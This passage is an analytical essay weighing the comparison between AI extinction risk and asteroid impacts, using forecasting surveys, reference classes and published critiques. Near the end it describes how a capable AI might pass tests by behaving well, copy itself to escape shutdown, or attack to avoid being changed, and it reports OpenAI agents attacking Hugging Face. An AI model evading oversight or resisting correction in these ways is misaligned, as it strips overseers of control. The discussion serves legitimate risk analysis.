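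The case against triggers is strongest for nuclear war. Nobody can measure its probability, so a trigger would have to depend on something visible, such as a rival moving its warheads. An automatic response could then start the war it was meant to prevent. Any fixed threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and a danger can stay just below it for years. For slower hazards such as pandemics, a trigger could release money or staff without committing anyone to drastic measures. As with the Shuttle, the people a trigger inconveniences should not be able to waive it.

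Delegated risks also need regular review, because people can start to neglect them without noticing. Shulman and Thornley describe a 2022 US Senate bill that required the president to set up a committee on global catastrophic risks and send Congress a detailed assessment, with experts' estimates and recommendations.

Reviewers should not take a quiet period as evidence that protection is unnecessary. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an earthquake simulation in which participants spent too little on protection when it worked, because they took the lack of damage to mean that earthquakes weren't very dangerous. When protection was useless, they spent more, because they blamed the damage on having spent too little. Reviewers would learn more from a practice emergency than from counting the years without a disaster.

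Reviews take up specialists' time and can still change nothing, as happened with NASA's repeated reviews of the Shuttle's seals. An agency that assesses its own work also has a reason to ask for a larger budget. An outside reviewer with some control over the budget might do better, although politicians would have to give up some control to create one.

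## Does the comparison with asteroids show how serious AI risk is?

People on both sides of the argument about AI risk compare AI with asteroids. Some say extinction from AI is like asteroid impacts in general, a remote danger that a few specialists can watch while everyone else lives normally. Others say AI is like an asteroid already heading for Earth, and that people who stay calm about it are in denial.

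### A matter for a few specialists

In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025), a reviewer with a background in social science and national security recalls finding extinction from AI "relatively exotic and far-fetched" before reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer thought it reasonable for a small number of experts to think about the risk, as they do about asteroid strikes. The reviewer also suspected AI executives of encouraging the idea because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

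The book partly changed the reviewer's mind. It argued for a ban that would cost AI companies money, which made its case seem sincere to the reviewer. The reviewer was also persuaded that nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so a company might cross the line by accident. But the reviewer saw no good reason to assume that an AI would want to survive or would pursue its goals without limit, and ended up "really just not sure" about the risk. Asteroids are different in this respect, because astronomers have a fairly good idea of how likely a large impact is.

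People who treat AI risk like asteroid risk assume that extinction from AI is about as unlikely as extinction from an asteroid impact, and that specialists can deal with the danger. NASA can find asteroids and must warn other agencies when the chance of an impact passes 1%. If a few experts think about AI risk but cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, then leaving the risk to them amounts to neglecting it.

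### An asteroid on its way

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) compared how people respond to the two risks. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, and half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, he would expect a rush to deflect it. Half of the AI researchers in a recent survey had given AI at least that chance of causing extinction, yet he thought the main responses were denial, mockery and resignation. His title refers to a film in which scientists have a workable plan to save the Earth but can't get politicians or the media to take them seriously.

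Tegmark restated common objections to concern about AI risk as things people might say about the asteroid. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from bias and job losses became a complaint that the asteroid distracts from climate change. The argument that AI is too useful to stop became "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable".

These parodies persuade only readers who already think the danger from AI is real. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can sensibly spend the time on bias instead. Tegmark does argue separately that the danger is real. He says that intelligence is information processing, which computers can do as well as brains, and that an AI able to design better AI could improve very quickly. He says it might then destroy people without hating them, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino. His case depends on these arguments,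 and the comparison with asteroids does not affect their strength.

The 10% figure is also less reliable than a 10% estimate for an asteroid impact, which other astronomers could check by repeating the calculation. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that in 2023 it put three versions of the question to different researchers, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed the question. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

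### How far apart the two comparisons are

The chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year. From 2022 to 2100 that comes to

78 × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.3 million.

Tegmark's 10% is nearly 130,000 times as large. People who make the two comparisons therefore disagree about how likely extinction is, and each group takes its own estimate for granted in its comparison.

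Most published forecasts fall between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and included "superforecasters" (people with a good record of predicting events over short periods) and experts on various dangers. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. These are about 5,000 and 38,000 times the asteroid risk over the same years.

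The real gap is probably wider, because a 10 km asteroid might not kill everyone and astronomers have already found nearly all the largest ones. Some physicists proposed an asteroid test for colliders, and AI would fail it by a factor of thousands on either group's estimate. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero, and some of them could put AI in the same category as asteroids without contradicting their own estimates.

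Later estimates are also far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people who already disagreed about AI and worked together on the question. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey covered two scenarios: one where progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and one where progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

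| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 5% or 10% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration | The same | 20% |
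| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The 2026 figures are for a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, which would leave more than 7 billion people alive, so they are not estimates of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 12% for a catastrophe of that size and 3% for extinction, a ratio of four to one. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its figures would imply a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough because the two groups contained different people. But even 0.5% is nearly 7,000 times the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting Earth before 2100.

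If these estimates are even roughly right, AI is a much more serious danger than asteroids. But the two percentages may not be equally trustworthy, which is easy to overlook when dividing one by the other.

### A model for asteroids but not for AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the probabilities given for AI existential risk are guesses. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence about AI because a number looks calculated.

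A forecaster can support a probability with similar past events or a reliable model of how the event would happen. Astronomers do both, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to very large ones and estimating how much energy would cause a global disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither method works for AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it. Some researchers have tried to use the amount of computing the human brain does to predict when such an AI will arrive. Their assumptions are much less well supported than those of the asteroid model, and their method doesn't address loss of control.

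Forecasters who cannot use either method have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but hardly any changed their minds.

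A good record of forecasting ordinary events does not show that someone can judge very rare ones. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too, except that she never gives a figure below 1%. She will overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, yet her scores on elections and wars will be just as good. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart, depending on the scoring method.

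They also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster is safer giving a higher figure.

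But these biases don't show that the true probability is low, and there may be biases in the other direction. Tegmark points out that most AI researchers depend on money from technology companies, which gives them a reason not to see the danger. Any argument that nobody can justify an estimate of 3% would also apply to an estimate of one in a million.

### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number are still guessing. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, but one too vague to check. Governments also have to plan for dangers with no good reference class, such as the escalation of a war between nuclear powers.

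They add that changes in a forecast can be useful even if its exact level is doubtful. On Metaculus, forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began 13 days later. Newspapers were still publishing confident predictions on both sides during those weeks, so readers could not easily have learned elsewhere that an invasion was becoming more likely.

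The Ukraine example supports short-term forecasts much better than forecasts of extinction. The question of whether Russia would invade was settled within weeks, and forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true. Still, the forecasters are right that a decision about AI needs some judgement of how likely the danger is, whether or not anyone writes it down.

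A different reply is that AI does have reference classes. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of them for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI more capable than people, and estimated what each would imply. Some of his averages for a fifty-year period are:

| What he compared AI with | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Other proposed extinction threats, including asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% |
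| Accidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| The effect of newly capable species on other species | 6.7% |

Anyone who starts from asteroids and similar threats will therefore put the risk more than a thousand times lower than someone who starts from what humans did to mammoths and other large animals. One reason to start from asteroids is that AI is among many things people have said could end humanity, most of which are very unlikely to. But AI might also become the first thing on Earth to outthink humans, which supports the comparison with mammoths.

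Even within one reference class, the answer depends on how one counts. For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for events that have never happened. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

The estimate is about 6% if we count seven broad kinds of threatening invention and about 0.6% if we count eighty separate inventions, and we can't tell from history which count is right.

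Combining his reference classes in different ways gives estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He presents this range as a starting point for people to adjust, and admits that the work is rough and involves many personal judgements. The range is still a useful answer to anyone who thinks the danger is pure fantasy or that extinction is nearly certain, since few of his comparisons support either view. But AI fits several reference classes loosely and none well, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it has no record comparable to that of asteroid impacts.

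### Dangers that nobody can calculate

A danger can be real even if nobody can calculate its probability. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in *Munk AI debate*, an essay on a 2023 public debate about whether AI research poses an existential threat. Suppose astronomers see a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer to Earth each year. No model based on past data could give the probability that the aliens will wipe out humanity, but it would be absurd to call that probability negligible.

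Byrnes also imagines a giant meteor that will hit Earth in 2123. Nobody would deny that the meteor was an existential threat just because it was a century away. He was answering people who dismiss the danger from AI because it is decades away, and the example works well against them.

The threat in both examples is more definite than the threat from AI. Astronomers can see the fleet and know where the meteor is going, whereas people disagree about whether any AI will ever be able to kill everyone. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that people would believe in the meteor because several space agencies could check the calculation independently, and that no comparable groups exist for AI. Another replied that people would still treat an impact as an existential threat even if astronomers could say only that they couldn't rule it out. Perhaps, but people would want to know why the astronomers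 suspected an impact. Byrnes accepts that forecasting extinction from AI requires much longer arguments about technology, politics and the balance between attack and defence.

The philosopher Price used the *Challenger* accident to argue that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He applies the same rule to AI. An emergency room treats many people with chest pains who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court demands strong evidence of guilt, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the AI danger aside. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing the danger in a 2023 editorial without such proof.

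He suggests about 1 in 10 million, the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a very crude limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. With 8 billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean 800 expected deaths. A 10 km asteroid has about the same chance of hitting Earth in the next ten years.

Price considers the objection that engineers can measure the risks of a rocket, while the probabilities for AI are guesses. He replies that this is a difference of degree, because the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large trials either, and experts often have to turn rough judgements into probabilities. That is true, but the *Challenger* engineers had burnt seals from earlier flights as evidence, and nobody has comparable evidence of AI systems nearly causing human extinction.

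A second objection is that a rule like Price's would forbid almost anything, because a critic can always imagine a worse disaster, as in Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the people raising the alarm about AI include leading scientists, and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This reply depends on those probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. But the case still differs from the mugging, where one stranger with an obvious motive makes up a number.

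Under Price's rule, a small chance of extinction is enough reason to test AI systems, monitor their use and pay for independent research, because these measures cost little compared with the possible loss. It is a weaker reason for restrictions with serious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Many people benefit from these models, and a government that took them away would owe those people a stronger justification than a forecaster's intuitive estimate.

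### People build AI and can stop

The risk from AI depends on what people do, including how they respond to forecasts of the risk. Asteroids are different because nobody builds them, and worrying about one does not change its path.

Byrnes uses the example of fire. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can call the danger small. The fire chief has to treat it as extremely serious, because it stays small only as long as the fire department does its work. In the debate, the AI scientist Yann LeCun said that AI was not an existential threat because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. The two sides could agree on the final probability of catastrophe and still give opposite answers about whether AI is an existential threat.

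Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% if companies take no precautions and 1% if governments make them take strict ones. A forecaster who expects the strict precautions will say 1%. If a minister then cancels them because 1% seems low, the chance goes back to 10%. Anyone who quotes a low estimate for AI should therefore say what it assumes people will do.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some forecasters in the 2026 survey similarly assumed that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event did not lead to new laws, those forecasters would have reason to raise their estimates of the larger catastrophe.

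Stopping AI is easier in principle than stopping an asteroid, because a company can halt its own work without building a spacecraft, but it may be harder in practice. Tegmark wrote that no company could pause alone because its rivals would carry on, and that many people objected that China would carry on too. By contrast, every country would gain from deflecting an asteroid that threatened them all, and none would gain by leaving it alone.

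### What stopping would cost

People would also give up something valuable if they stopped building AI. Suppose a year's delay would cost a million lives because new medicines arrived a year late. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, the delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is one in a million, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. The only cost of stopping an asteroid is the cost of the mission.

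AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine research. One commenter suggested to Byrnes that people weigh the catastrophes AI might prevent against those it might cause. He replied that people should estimate both and then decide, without merging them into a single score for or against AI. Even if AI prevented more catastrophes than it caused, it would still be worth looking for ways to make it safer.

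### Estimates that go out of date

Further observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth because it keeps to its orbit while astronomers study it, whereas AI changes while people study it. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

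More information may not lead people to agree either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast into separate claims. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed about what AI would do later and about what causes what, but seldom about what AI could currently do. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the state of the technology, but differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

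Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people don't always give their real reasons in an interview. But the finding fits the tournament, where months of discussion changed few minds, whereas astronomers who disagreed about an asteroid's orbit could check it with new observations.

### Whether people could correct a dangerous AI

A sufficiently capable AI might evade detection by behaving well during tests, or evade efforts to stop it by copying itself to other computers. Because an asteroid can't react to attempts to detect or deflect it, AI is potentially worse than an asteroid of the same probability. Its reactions might cause an otherwise sound plan to fail.

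Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one chance to make a powerful AI safe. Engineers can study an AI and fix its faults before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, but by then their methods must already work, because no one would survive the first serious failure to correct it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject such a sharp division. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say could destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They say Microsoft is already like this, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect engineers to find and fix problems during this stage, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. They point out that OpenAI's models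 became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

The reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had a similar doubt. An AI that wanted to preserve itself might attack before it was strong enough to win, because it feared that its developers were about to change it. The attack would be dangerous, but it would also be a warning.

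How reassuring this is depends on how fast AI improves and whether people act on the warnings. A middle stage of twenty years would allow many corrections, but one of a few weeks might allow none. An AI that understood its position might also wait before acting. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay. The attack fits the idea of a middle stage, because OpenAI still had time to respond, but it can't show how long that stage will last.

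### Arguments against analogies

Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and analogies in place of evidence. Its central analogy is with evolution, which "trained" people to have children but also left them with a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce equally strange desires.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts the whole network that produces the behaviour, so it is more like a child's upbringing. Someone raised where everyone thinks it wrong to charge interest on loans will usually come to think so too. On this analogy, AI systems will mostly turn out the way developers train them to.

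The reviewer also had trouble with the evolution analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares use artificial sweetener as an example of a desire going astray. People evolved to like sweetness as a sign of energy, and now they enjoy a substance that provides none. But evolution favours people who have children, and in rich countries too much sugar damages health and fertility, so replacing sugar with sweetener may help people have children. The reviewer complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop".

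People can also easily choose an analogy for the conclusion it supports. A pet chimpanzee may maul its owner when it grows up, while a golden retriever almost certainly won't, but neither example shows which animal an AI will resemble. Comparing AI with an asteroid instead of a new medicine similarly favors one conclusion from the start, because everyone already knows that asteroids are deadly and have no benefits.

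Analogies are hard to avoid. Barnett and colleagues themselves use analogies with Microsoft, genetic engineering, and a coworker who might have poisoned home-made cookies. Nobody has a tested theory of how AI more capable than people will behave, so even someone who extends current trends assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. An explicit analogy at least lets critics see the assumption and suggest a different one.

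Some commenters also disagreed with the essay about what kind of evidence is needed. If a danger appears only in very capable systems, tests on weaker ones will not reveal it, and people will have to rely partly on reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that an AI does not need alien desires to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be dangerous too. These replies show that a lack of direct evidence does not refute the argument for extinction, but they don't supply that evidence. A theory that fits every possible observation also gives no reason to prefer a high probability to a low one.

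### What the comparison can establish

The asteroid comparison can help test whether someone's views are consistent. A person who supports the search for asteroids but thinks extinction from AI deserves no attention must believe that the probability of it by 2100 is around one in a million or less, that nothing useful can be done about it, or that governments should ignore risks without a reliable model. Each of these positions is defensible. Someone who fears AI because a few experts give extinction a high probability should likewise be ready to explain why other experts' warnings deserve less attention.

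Treating AI and asteroids consistently doesn't require spending in proportion to risk, because the right budget for AI safety depends on how much of the risk the money would remove. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% risk from AI comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year, about 5,000 times the 80 expected from a 10 km asteroid. The White House requested $304 million for planetary defence in 2026, so proportional spending on AI safety would be about $1.5 trillion.

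Asteroids also show that an event can be possible even if nobody has lived through it. No human has seen a 10 km asteroid hit Earth, though one wiped out the dinosaurs. This is a good answer to the claim that human extinction can't happen because it never has, but it isn't evidence that AI could cause it.

Estimating the probability requires examining how AI might kill everyone. Suppose companies would have to build an AI more capable than people, the AI would have to act in a way that threatens human survival, and people would have to fail to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the total is 12.5%, close to the probability of impact for Tegmark's asteroid. At 10% for each step the total is 0.1%, and at 1% it is one in a million, about the same as the chance of a real 10 km asteroid hitting Earth by 2100. Choosing between these figures requires evidence about AI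 systems and the people who control them, which the asteroid comparison doesn't provide.
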